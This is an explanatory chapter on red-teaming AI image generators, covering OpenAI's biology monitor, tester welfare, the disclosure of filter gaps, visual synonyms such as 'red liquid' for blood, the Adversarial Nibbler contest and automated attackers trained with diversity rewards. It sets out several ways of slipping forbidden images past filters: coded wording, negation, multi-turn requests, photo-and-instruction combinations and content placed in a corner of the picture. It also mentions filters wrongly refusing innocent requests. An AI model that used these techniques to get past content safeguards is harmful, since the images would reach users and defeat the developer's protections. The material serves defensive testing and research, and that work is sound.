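OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. It then asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. In limited cases, the expert found the images accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI therefore chose its mitigations as if the model had high capability in biology, one of the areas of severe risk it tracks. It also wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy, which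 its monitor enforces.

This was a cautious response to fairly thin evidence. OpenAI mentions only one expert and doesn't say how many images the expert examined or how many were dangerous. The expert estimated what a novice could do with the images, but no novice tried to use them. A direct experiment would compare people who had the diagrams with people who had only ordinary sources, but it could teach the first group to make a toxin, so researchers can give novices a harmless substitute task instead.

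OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category. It reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of the systems that block dangerous biology in text, but gives no figures. If all 772 images violated the policy, OpenAI could measure recall but not precision, which also requires acceptable images such as textbook diagrams of cells. OpenAI doesn't describe any acceptable images in the set, so readers can't judge how often the monitor would wrongly block a biology teacher's images.

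The size of the test set probably doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the figures. If the monitor had caught 95% of 772 images, the margin of error from sampling would have been only about 1.5 percentage points either way. OpenAI published exact catch rates for Images 2.0 in its broader test of categories such as violence and sexual content. It may have judged that the biological figures would help attackers, but it gives no reason for omitting them. From a recall of 95%, attackers could expect about one success in 20 tries, if each try were independent, but they could also discover that for themselves at the risk of losing their accounts. Outsiders who want to check OpenAI's conclusion don't have that option. OpenAI could give them some assurance by showing the figures to an independent reviewer and publishing the reviewer's verdict.

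### Harm to testers

Looking at violent or abusive images all day can harm people's mental health. Rodriguez and colleagues write that one use of abuse classifiers is to protect investigators from the risks of high-volume exposure. Red teamers have an additional burden because they have to imagine a prohibited image and then keep trying until the model produces it.

A more precise classifier relieves only part of this burden. In the invented comparison above, reviewers would see 480 fewer harmless images but the same 250 abusive ones. Hash matching can reduce the number of abusive images they see, because once a reviewer has confirmed an image and its fingerprint is on a list, software can recognise later copies without anyone looking again. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that every viewing is a fresh violation of the child in the picture, so avoiding repeat viewings also spares the child.

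OpenAI's guide recommends training, support and a wellbeing programme for reviewers, along with tools that limit unnecessary exposure. At OpenAI, human experts review possible child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. The UK government promised to set up a group of experts to design safeguards for its authorised testers, including support for their wellbeing. These measures are sensible, but neither OpenAI nor the government offers evidence of how well they work.

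A red team can also design tests to reduce testers' exposure. The clown finding needed ten repeat trials. If a finding about gore needed as many, a model could grade them while a person checked only one or two. Testers can view pictures small, blurred or in black and white until they need the detail. They should be able to turn down a category or leave it partway through without losing pay, which matters especially for contractors whose pay includes a bonus.

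### Publishing a gap without teaching it

Reporting a filter's weakness can help people exploit it. François and colleagues reply that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that security experts broadly agree that relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good. They recommend defence-in-depth instead. Their argument is convincing for model cards. A safety team that knows its classifier is weak on one kind of image can send more of those images to human reviewers, while an offender learns only that such images are somewhat more likely to get through.

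The case for publishing is much weaker for a working prompt, which anybody can copy without skill. Repairing the filter doesn't make the prompt safe to publish, because it may still work on another company's system. The full finding should therefore go only to the people repairing the filter and, privately, to other developers likely to have the same weakness. OpenAI already exchanges signals about child exploitation with other platforms through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, and developers could share serious filter failures in a similar way.

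The public version can still name the type of content, the layers that failed, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the fix worked when testers tried again. For biology, even the type of input may reveal too much, and the developer may have to publish only the counts. Outside researchers who test without the developer's permission have to make the same choices with less legal protection.

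## Searching by hand: visual synonyms and other inputs that filters miss

Testers who search by hand guess what a filter can't detect, then test the guess. The classic result is the visual synonym, a phrase that means something quite different from another but can produce the same picture. Visual synonyms can get past a text filter because it checks the words of a request, not the shapes and colours the generator turns them into.

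### Two phrases, one picture

In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter about the first preview of OpenAI's image generator, Fawzi gives the example of a system that refuses to draw a man with blood all over his shirt but will draw him covered in ketchup. Most people who saw the second picture would assume the ketchup was blood.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turned this idea into a definition that researchers can measure. An image generator contains a text encoder, which converts a phrase into a long list of numbers, or vector. Phrases with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and a measure called cosine similarity is close to 1 when two directions nearly coincide. The definition compares three phrases: an explicit one, the suspected synonym, and a harmless control that is worded like the synonym. With "blood", "red liquid" and "blue liquid" in these roles,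 the first condition is

cos(red liquid, blue liquid) − cos(red liquid, blood) ≥ δ

where δ is a margin greater than zero. If the first similarity were 0.9 and the second 0.3, the gap would be 0.6, and a filter working from these vectors would probably treat red liquid much as it treats blue liquid. The second condition concerns the pictures. The picture of red liquid has to differ from the picture of blue liquid and come close to the picture of blood. A tester can use the same control without any mathematics. If only the red version looks like a wound, the colour is responsible.

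Huang and colleagues also looked at when the forbidden content appears. Many image generators make a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator that anyone can download, the researchers measured how closely each unfinished picture resembled an unfinished picture of a bloody scene. The results for visual synonyms were similar to those for harmless prompts in the early steps, then moved towards those for explicit prompts in the middle steps. A filter that checks only the prompt therefore runs before any gore has appeared.

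Defences on the text side can still help. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no added defences, automated classifiers found nudity in 98% of the pictures it drew from visual synonyms for nudity, and violence in 65% of those it drew from synonyms for violence. SafeGuider, a defence that looks for suspicious prompts in their encoded form and removes unsafe features from them, reduced these rates to 37% and 11%. It did better on a set of more direct sexual prompts, where the rate fell from 45% to 7%. Huang and colleagues describe visual synonyms as a structural blind spot in existing defences, but their figures suggest that such defences can be partly effective, at least against violence. Their violence classifier may also have mistaken some harmless red liquid for blood. They tested generators with one defence at a time, so the percentages don't show how often such phrases would get past a commercial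 system that combines several.

Adding each new phrase to a blocklist isn't enough, because people can always invent another description. A developer that blocked every mention of ketchup would also have to refuse a burger restaurant's advertisement. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in defences that act inside the generator, where suppressing blood too broadly can spoil pictures of ketchup. An image filter doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but it still has to determine from the rest of the picture whether a red stain belongs to a barbecue or a stabbing. The policy has to specify which of the two matters.

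### A term from image search

The phrase "visual synonym" is older than AI image generators and originally had nothing to do with evading filters. Around 2010, software for finding similar photographs often divided each one into small patches and grouped the patches that looked alike. Researchers called these groups "visual words", and a large vocabulary could contain a million of them. Two photographs of the same church window, taken in different light or from different angles, could produce different visual words, so the software might fail to match them.

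*Landmark Image Retrieval Using Visual Synonyms* (2010) used the term "visual synonyms" for pairs of distant visual words that were still likely to represent similar patches. Gavves, Snoek and Smeulders (2012), in *Visual synonyms for landmark image retrieval*, found such pairs by aligning two photographs of the same building and looking for patches at the same spot that had different visual words. Using these pairs, they matched the performance of the best comparable method with a vocabulary 98% smaller. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Synonym Dictionary for Visual Object Retrieval*, treated visual words that appeared in similar surroundings as synonyms and added them to a search so that it found more of the right pictures.

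Ahmad and colleagues cite the 2011 and 2012 papers when they use "visual synonyms" for inputs that get past filters, but the term's meaning had changed by then. It originally meant pairs of codes for pieces of photographs, which researchers linked to make software recognise more. It now means pairs of ordinary phrases that a filter has not linked, which benefits the person typing them. In both cases a computer treats two things as very different although they look the same to a person, so the older research also describes what a repaired filter would have to learn.

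### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had used classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content from DALL·E 2's training data, and in April 2022 it began previewing the system to a small group of trusted users. One of them wrote *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, an account of a week with the system that quotes OpenAI's own description of its risks. OpenAI wrote that filtering the training data had weakened DALL·E 2's response to explicit requests, but that users could still "describe the desired content visually and get similar results". It listed this gap as open while people outside the company were already using the system, and added that an effective remedy would require prompt classifiers trained on the pictures that prompts lead to, as well as on explicit wording.

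In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues wrote instead that OpenAI had "reinforced the mitigations before deploying the system". They cite the same 2022 description of risks for the DALL·E work.

Both versions can be true if "deploying" refers to the wider release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that the company had improved its text filters, and OpenAI opened a public beta in July. The improvements could have included a defence against visual synonyms. But if the preview counts as deployment, the gap still existed when the first users got access. In either case, OpenAI claims only to have strengthened the defences, not to have closed the gap.

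In October 2023, OpenAI reported that adversarial testing had found early versions of its next model, DALL·E 3, prone to visual synonyms too. It concluded that they exposed a weakness of input classifiers and showed the need for several layers of protection. DALL·E 3 followed detailed descriptions more faithfully than its predecessor, which may have made it easier to get a forbidden picture by describing it, though OpenAI doesn't suggest this explanation. OpenAI reported the finding under sexual content, but its only example was "red liquid" for blood, which the ketchup example also concerns. It had good reason not to publish the sexual phrases, since readers could have tried them on other generators.

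OpenAI never disclosed how many visual synonyms the red teamers found, how many attempts they needed, or how often the phrases worked before and after the repair, though it could have published such numbers without revealing any phrases. "Reinforcement" could describe a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% or from 60% to 1%. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI fixed the weakness, although it is good evidence that people searching by hand can find a whole category of weakness that a developer's filters miss.

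### Sexual images nobody asked for

Some innocent phrases produce sexual images the user didn't want. For example, someone asks for a person enjoying a picnic in a park and gets a suggestive picture. OpenAI treats this unsolicited content separately from visual synonyms, which people use to get forbidden pictures on purpose. Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced unsolicited suggestive pictures of both men and women, but the problem was most noticeable in pictures of women.

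A filter can't detect intent, and two people with different intentions can type the same words. Testers know what they intended and should record it, because deliberate and accidental cases need different remedies. It is reasonable to refuse a person who deliberately asks for a forbidden picture, and to suspend the account after repeated attempts. But a person who asks for a picnic should get a picture of a picnic, even if the generator first produces something forbidden, because a refusal would punish the user for the generator's mistake. OpenAI handled this in DALL·E 3 by generating the picture again while steering it away from sexual content.

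*DataPerf* (2022), which describes a set of benchmarks and competitions for AI data, gives two reasons to look for safe-seeming prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. Text filters have the most trouble catching these prompts, and they can harm users who meant no harm. A child who asks for a picture of a beach, unlike a determined attacker, doesn't know that an unsafe picture may appear.

The two problems also call for different searches. To find a visual synonym, a tester keeps changing a phrase until it works. To find unsolicited images, the tester has to generate many pictures from ordinary requests, because the failure may be rare. Suppose a request for a picnic produces a sexualised picture once in 200 attempts. A tester who generates ten pictures has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Since OpenAI found that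 the problem affected pictures of women most, the tester should also repeat each request with only the person's sex changed.

At launch, DALL·E 3 produced unintended or borderline sexual images in 0.7% of cases when OpenAI tested it on a set of prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI describes this as a drop but gives no starting figure, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 0.7% is also not a measure of visual synonyms, for which OpenAI published no rate.

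### How a tester searches

The invented children's hospital that forbids pictures of clowns is a convenient example for demonstrating a search, because nobody can misuse the result. Tester 12 got a red-nosed circus performer past both filters and now wants to know why it worked.

The first guess is that the prompt filter reacts to the word "clown" and not to the idea of one. A harmless way to check is to ask for a clownfish on a coral reef. This request breaks no policy, so if the service refuses it, the filter is probably matching letters. An early DALL·E 2 user describes running into a similar problem by accident in *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*. The system rejected requests that named the painter Camille Pissarro or the whale Moby Dick, and the user suspected that it was reacting to a rude word hidden in each name. To get a picture of the whale, the user followed OpenAI's own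 explanation of visual synonyms and described it instead of naming it. A person with an innocent request thus needed the same trick as an attacker, which suggests that the filter was checking the wrong thing.

The tester then has to work out which layer reacted to each probe. A quick refusal usually comes from the prompt layer or the chat model, while a refusal that takes as long as generating an image suggests the image layer. Timing is only a clue, because a busy server can also cause a delay. If the tester has noted the time of each attempt, the developer's logs can show which layer reacted.

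Next, the tester changes one thing at a time, because if two things changed together, either could have caused a difference in the results. Without the red nose, the service might draw somebody whom one grader calls a clown and another calls a mime, and the written rule should address such cases. The tester could then put the nose back and move the performer from a circus ring to a hospital corridor. Suppose the image filter blocks three of ten pictures in the ring and six of ten in the corridor. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance with so few pictures, so the tester should draw perhaps a hundred of each before suggesting to the developer that the filter may have learned to associate circus rings with harmless entertainment.

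Testers record every attempt, including the ones that fail. A refused probe shows that a layer works, saves the next tester from trying it again, and gives the developer a test to rerun after a repair to check that the layer still refuses it. Fifty ways to describe a red nose amount to one finding, so when five variants in a row have taught the tester nothing new, it's time to try another guess.

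Testers should use harmless probes for as long as they can, because this reduces both the number of disturbing pictures anyone has to look at and the risk of producing something illegal. A trick that works for clowns may fail for blood, so once a probe has exposed a weakness, testers need to confirm it with a few attempts at the real target, if the law allows.

### Kinds of gap

Testers can sort findings by subject, such as nudity or gore, to see where a filter fails. Sorting them by the weakness that let each input through shows why it fails, so testers can more easily guess what else will get through and developers know which layer to repair.

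| Gap | Weakness | Layer that ought to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The prompt filter recognises the usual names of a forbidden thing but not descriptions, codes or double meanings | The image layer, or a prompt monitor that reasons about intent |
| Context | The filter checks each element separately, although the setting or combination breaks the rule | A monitor that reads the whole request against the written policy, then the image layer |
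| Language | The prompt filter learned mostly from one language or culture | A prompt layer tested in the language concerned, then the image layer |
| Several turns | The filter checks only the latest message | A monitor that reads the whole conversation, and the image layer at each turn |
| Image and text combined | Separate filters pass a photograph and an instruction that are harmful together | A monitor that examines both before the system makes the edit, then the image layer |
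| Missing category | No filter looks for this kind of content | The prompt and image layers, once the developer adds the category |

Negation is another kind of wording gap, like visual synonyms, and it can affect innocent users. Image generators often ignore words such as "no" and "without", so a person who asks for an accident scene without gore may get the gore anyway. The text filter may even treat the extra words as a sign of good intentions.

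Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew forbidden nudity when the setting was medical. A tester looking for similar gaps would try other settings where people expect to see content the policy otherwise restricts, such as an art class or a war museum. The tester should also include legitimate requests from the same settings.

Translation is only one source of language gaps. Prompts that researchers built from pieces of words in several languages got past simple keyword filters, and the generator still drew the intended subject. Some phrases are harmless in most places but have a sexual or insulting meaning in one country, and a tester from elsewhere wouldn't think of trying them. The image filter depends less on language, but it will miss a foreign slur on a sign if it can't read the sign.

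A user can spread a prohibited request across several messages, none of which breaks a rule by itself. The hospital's tester could ask for an acrobat, then white face paint, then larger shoes, and finally a red nose. A filter that checks only "add a red nose" would find no violation. A monitor that checks all four messages together is more likely to detect the attempt, and the image layer can check the picture each time it changes.

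Editing tools create a similar problem because much of the content arrives in the uploaded picture. Inpainting, for instance, lets a user select part of an image and have the system redraw it. OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) summarises a talk in which Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, singled out DALL·E's inpainting tool as a source of unusual challenges. The instruction can be short and bland when the photograph supplies the person, the pose and the setting. OpenAI's monitor checks both the instruction and the image, so a test of it should include pairs that are harmful only in combination.

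Testers sometimes need no trick, because a filter may not cover everything the policy forbids. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter released with Stable Diffusion blocked sexual content but did not check for violence or gore. Its makers had obscured the filter and hardly documented it, so a developer who added the model to a product could easily have assumed that violence and gore were covered. A tester should make one plain request in every forbidden category before trying anything clever.

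The image layer appears in every row of the table because it checks the finished picture, however the user produced it. It still can't replace the other layers, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. OpenAI also found that its image classifier for DALL·E 3 struggled when only a small area of a picture was offensive, so testers should try placing forbidden content in a corner or in the background. When a forbidden picture reaches the user, as the hospital's clown did, every layer has failed, and repairing only one leaves the service with no backup.

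### Adversarial Nibbler

The best public evidence on innocent-looking prompts comes from a competition that began in 2023. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023) describes the plan. Machine-learning contests usually fix the data and ask entrants to build models, but here the organisers fixed the models and asked the public to find prompts that seemed safe and produced unsafe pictures. They hoped the public would find problems that the few testers employed by AI companies had missed.

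*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. The participant could keep changing the prompt until a harmful picture appeared, then submit that picture and answer four questions about the method of attack, a plainer wording of what the picture showed, the type of harm and any group of people it targeted. The plainer wording is useful, and other red teams could ask for it too, because it gives the developer a pair of phrases, one that the filter should already block and one that got through.

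Five raters from a pool of 14 professionals trained in safety work checked each submission. The participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. A multiplier raised the scores of participants whose prompts covered more subjects and more kinds of failure, so submitting many versions of one trick earned fewer points than finding a new one.

The 214 participants tried about 12,000 different prompts, but only 88 people submitted anything. They submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures, with about 1,240 different prompts. One participant tried more than 7,000 prompts and supplied 37% of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a sample of that person's work to keep it from dominating the results. Although anyone could enter the contest, an estimated 57.5% of participants were in North America, and hardly any were in Africa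 or Oceania.

Human raters judged 731 of the submitted prompts unsafe, meaning that fewer than three of the five raters called them safe. Google's own text safety classifiers flagged 227 of these, a recall of 31%. Misses were most frequent for coded language, visual similarity and prompts aimed at people's sexual orientation. Google's image classifiers did far better on the pictures, with a recall of about 86%. Participants had submitted only prompts that had already produced something they considered harmful, so neither figure applies to everyday requests. But the gap between the two supports OpenAI's view that a text filter alone is not enough.

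Better text classifiers would have solved only part of the problem. The raters judged 789 prompts safe, but about 470 of those led to pictures they judged unsafe, which made up roughly 44% of all the unsafe pictures. A prompt filter that agreed perfectly with the raters would have let all of these prompts through. Blocking the pictures would require an image filter, or a prompt filter trained on the pictures that prompts produce.

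Raters and participants agreed about some harms much more than others. Participants labelled 821 submissions sexually explicit, and three or more raters applied that label to 769. The numbers were 322 and 214 for violence, and 407 and 3 for stereotypes and bias. Quaye and colleagues attribute the low agreement on stereotypes and bias to differences in people's backgrounds and experience, and acknowledge that the professional raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A red team that asks a similar panel to confirm findings about stereotypes could discard nearly all of them.

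Participants often couldn't name the trick they had used, and they chose "no concrete attack used" for half of the submissions, while 14% relied on visual similarity. The organisers had prepared a list of likely methods, but they had to read the participants' written explanations to identify others, including negation, vague phrases and gaps in the models' knowledge of religions and cultures. For example, one vague phrase for a weekly religious service produced pictures of Muslims only. A fixed list of attacks would have missed these methods, which is a good reason to let human testers explain in writing what they did.

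After four rounds, the collection contained 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were unique. A follow-up paper, *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), sorted the methods into seven strategies. Visual similarity and coded language appear mostly in deliberate attacks. The other five could also occur in prompts from users who want nothing forbidden: vagueness, negation, double meanings, and references to particular places or groups of people. The collection had eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones, so the researchers selected 250 from each of four categories before using language models to write variations. They used only the older generators from the original contest, which made the comparison fair but left open how current systems would perform.

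Searching by hand is slow. The first round took three months to produce about 1,240 prompts. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) argues that crowdsourcing, the contest's method, doesn't scale. It replaces the participants with one model that rewrites the prompt after each picture and another that judges the result.

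## Searching with AI models: from a few examples to thousands

The description of a circus performer that got past the children's hospital's filters is only one example. The developer still has to learn how many other descriptions get past them, and whether a repair blocks those too. Writing a thousand more by hand would take weeks, and people would have to start again whenever the developer wanted a fresh set. Developers therefore use language models to generate many variations on the examples people find.

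Besides being slow and expensive, manual red teaming can give inconsistent results and incomplete coverage, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). Ahmad and colleagues emphasise repeatability, since OpenAI can save a red team's prompts as a test and run it quickly and cheaply on later versions. A saved test also makes versions easier to compare, because if different people attack each version, a drop in failures may only mean that the second group was less skilled.

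### Expanding the red team's prompts

For some of the gaps that red teamers had found in DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on theirs. It then gave the enlarged set to the chat model that writes requests for DALL·E 3. Before DALL·E 3 generated any images, a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the chat model had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy.

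For the hospital, the seed might be the red-nosed circus performer, and a variant might be a party entertainer with a painted smile. The chat model would pass if it refused, or if it asked the image generator for an entertainer in ordinary clothes.

This check takes little computing power because it needs no pictures, but without them it can miss visual synonyms. GPT-4 also wrote the variants, served as ChatGPT's chat model and marked the failures, so if it didn't recognise a coded phrase, it probably wouldn't write it, refuse it or mark it as a failure.

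Prompts written by a model can also be easier to block than those from real users. OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with 500 prompts written by GPT-4 that requested public figures, and none of the pictures showed one. It then tried 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% did. That is only three or four pictures, so the difference could be due to chance. But the users' prompts were less explicit, and a chat model that removes names from prompts can't do so when the public figure isn't named. Synthetic prompts were more useful where real examples were scarce, as with innocent requests that produce suggestive pictures.

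### Conversations written from the policy

OpenAI also started from the policy itself when testing the image generator built into GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes thousands of synthetic conversations that probed each part of the policy, some of them with uploaded images. These synthetic conversations supplemented an automated test that OpenAI had built from thousands of outside red teamers' conversations.

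Working from the policy helps a developer cover rules that no tester attacked and run large tests of a single subject. OpenAI's synthetic set had 927 examples on erotic content, compared with 364 in the human set. A developer could use the hospital's rule against clowns to produce a direct request for a clown, a photograph of a man with an instruction to add face paint, and a request for a clownfish, which the filters should allow.

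The safety stack scored about the same on the human and synthetic sets, which OpenAI took as further evidence that its policies worked consistently. This evidence is fairly weak, because two sets can have the same failure rate even if the kinds of failure are completely different. Comparing the failures themselves would have been more informative. Conversations written from a policy are also likely to concentrate on harms that the policy's writers foresaw, so they can't replace open-ended testing.

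### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

A model can also search actively, by trying an attack, receiving a score and adjusting. Developers usually train such an attacker through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. But an attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on one trick. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes this problem and its opposite, in which an attacker produces many new ideas that don't work.

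The arithmetic of training shows how the repetition starts. Chris Tava of Microsoft used a common method in which the attacker writes 16 attacks for the same goal. Each attack gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then weights the attack by its advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward of the 16 attacks and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose four attacks on the hospital's filters succeed, three with circus performers and one with Pierrot, the sad white-faced clown of French pantomime. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Pierrot earns no extra credit for being different. The circus wording gets three pushes upward and Pierrot gets one, so the next batch will probably contain more circus performers, and the imbalance can grow.

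*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the effect in three training runs against a text model. After 24 updates, the variety of the attacks had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level, while the share of goals that the attacker achieved on its first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the search was going well. A short trial could also have misled the developer, because variety rose at first in two of the runs.

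One possible cause was that the target kept learning to refuse familiar attacks, which left fewer that worked. Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tested this by training an attacker against a target that never changed. After 12 updates, the variety of its attacks had fallen to about 50% of its starting level, compared with 89% when the target was also retrained. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the attacker clearly didn't need a changing target to become repetitive. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding the attacker only for success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, which gave training a pattern to reinforce.

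Because the system stays frozen during each round of a stress test, a longer automated search is likely to find a larger share of repeats.

### Rewarding variety

OpenAI had proposed a remedy two years earlier in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The team first used a language model to produce many different goals, by brainstorming or by reworking attacks that people had written. They then trained an attacker with two main rewards.

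The reward for success depended on the goal. If the goal was to get instructions for stealing a car, another model judged whether the target's answer contained them. For unsafe content, the researchers averaged this judgement with the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier.

The reward for variety was 1 minus the new attack's similarity to the closest of the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal, so an attack with a similarity of 0.9 earned 0.1. In one version, the researchers removed the subject of the attack from the comparison so that only its style counted. Without this step, an attacker can earn the reward by keeping one format, such as a request for a satirical article, and changing only the crime.

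Beutel and colleagues multiplied the rewards for success and variety, so a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on the other. A repeated trick that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety earns 0.09, while a new trick that scores 0.6 and 0.7 earns 0.42. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise appear original by adding filler.

They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, a text model that is now long out of date, with these results for unsafe content:

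| How the attacker worked | Variety of attacks | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Trained on specific goals, without the variety reward | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Trained on specific goals, with the variety reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Trained on specific goals, with the variety reward for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

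The attacker trained for success alone wrote nearly identical attacks. Adding the variety reward made the attacks differ much more but lowered the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. These success rates count any answer that the moderation classifier flagged, even if it had little to do with the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked the goals themselves, the attackers with the variety reward achieved only 3% of them, and the one without it achieved 15%. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier. A report that such a tool covered 600 kinds of harm therefore doesn't show how many it produced.

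The measure of variety is imperfect, since an older method in the same experiment scored fairly well on it even though its attacks looked much alike to a human reader. Results also differed considerably between training runs.

Newer work has not removed the trade-off. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a penalty for attacks that resembled a reference set. The attacker then succeeded slightly less often in conditions like those it was trained in, but more often in unfamiliar ones. But the penalty made training collapse under some settings, including those that had worked best without it, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

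### What developers report now

In 2025, OpenAI reported testing GPT-4o's image generator with human red teaming, synthetic conversations and prompts based on real-world use. In April 2026, it ran 3,112 adversarial prompts through Images 2.0, and in September it tested Images 2.5 on a fixed set. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models wrote the prompts for either 2026 test, or whether any came from an active search.

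"Automated evaluation" can therefore mean that software replayed a saved list of prompts. This is useful for comparing versions, as OpenAI did with Images 2.5 and Images 2.0. But it can't reveal a gap that none of the prompts test, and OpenAI limits its findings to the prompts and configurations it used. Tava says Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT also handles recurring tasks, but cites experience from more than 100 products as evidence that human judgement remains essential.

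Active search is still worth the effort. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *GenBreak* that automatically written prompts got past the filters of three commercial image services and produced nudity in 70%, 30% and 47% of attempts.

### People and models compared

The largest direct comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from security puzzles, in which users try to make a language model reveal a secret or break some other rule. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But on some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times as fast when they succeeded.

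The comparison probably overstates the advantage of automation. Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so users who gave up quickly counted as manual failures. People who can write attack software may also be more skilled to begin with. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the puzzle platform. Each puzzle also had a definite solution that software could verify, whereas a person has to judge whether a picture breaks a content policy.

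*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attacks are generally hard to compare. Human attackers range from beginners to experts, so their average result is a poor guide to what a good one can do. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, which makes their success rate per attempt look poor even if they find more failures per hour. For a stress test, it is more useful to compare how many kinds of gap each method finds for the same money.

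On that measure, people seem better at finding new kinds of gaps, while models seem better at finding out how far each gap extends. Participants in the Adversarial Nibbler contest, for instance, used methods that its organisers hadn't listed. A model can try one of those methods on hundreds of subjects overnight.

Overnight searches create new work, because a person or a program has to grade the results. Quaye and colleagues tested their expanded collection on five image generators and got more than 138,000 pictures. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need over 380 hours. The team used automated classifiers instead, so the classifiers' errors affect every result.

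Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, notes that automation can save money and spare people from distressing material. How much it spares them depends on who grades the results, since a productive search creates more disturbing pictures than a person would. An unattended search for sexual images could also produce illegal ones, so the rules for stopping a test have to apply to the software too. Suh warns that relying too much on automation can reduce testers' control over their work, which their expertise depends on. For example, a tester who only approves a model's findings has little chance to follow a hunch.

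### Blind spots that variants inherit

Quaye and colleagues' expansion of the Adversarial Nibbler prompts shows the appeal and limits of working from seeds. They gave four language models 1,000 human-written prompts as seeds. For each seed, every model wrote five variants using each of the contest's seven strategies. Software then grouped the 20 candidates for each strategy by similarity and kept four that differed from one another. At 28 variants per seed, this should have produced 28,000, but the researchers ended up with 27,650. After setup, the process took about 12 hours, compared with the months spent collecting the original prompts.

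The new prompts mentioned 535 places, compared with 58 in the seeds. The new collection was 28 times as large, but size doesn't explain the whole increase. A separate set of only 1,050 prompts, which the models wrote from the strategies without any seeds, mentioned 130 places.

The effect on success was mixed. One nudity detector flagged 31% of the new pictures and 41% of the originals, while a second filter flagged 36% of the new pictures and 15% of the originals. A third classifier, which covers harms such as violence and hate, flagged 12% of the new pictures and 18% of the originals. The comparison was uneven because contest participants had chosen the original pictures for being harmful, whereas each new prompt got one attempt on each generator.

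A model can put Lagos or Lima into a prompt but leave out the local slang that a filter would miss. Quaye and colleagues warn that language models are trained mainly on English text and may fall back on stereotypes. Narrow seeds can also limit the variety of prompts. If every seed for the hospital's test mentions a red nose, the variants may only reword that detail and never include Pierrot, a clown without one.

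The writing model's own safety training can leave further gaps. The 350 variants were missing because some models refused to expand particularly sensitive prompts, which are the ones a red team most needs to test. Beutel and colleagues avoided refusals by starting from a model without safety training, but a developer then has to guard the resulting attack model closely.

Variants of one seed also tend to succeed or fail together, so a large set of them provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts. To estimate how many unrelated prompts would provide the same evidence, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ were 0.3 and each seed had 28 variants, the divisor would be 9.1, and 27,650 prompts would provide as much evidence as about 3,000 unrelated ones.

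Using several writing models, as Quaye and colleagues did, reduces dependence on any one of them, though models trained on similar text may share blind spots. Choosing a writing model from a different family than the filter's also helps. To check for inherited blind spots, a developer can set aside a fifth of the kinds of filter gap that people found, generate variants of the rest, and see whether any of the variants resemble those set aside. If none do, the developer needs more human testers before more variants.

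## Scoring the test: how much gets through

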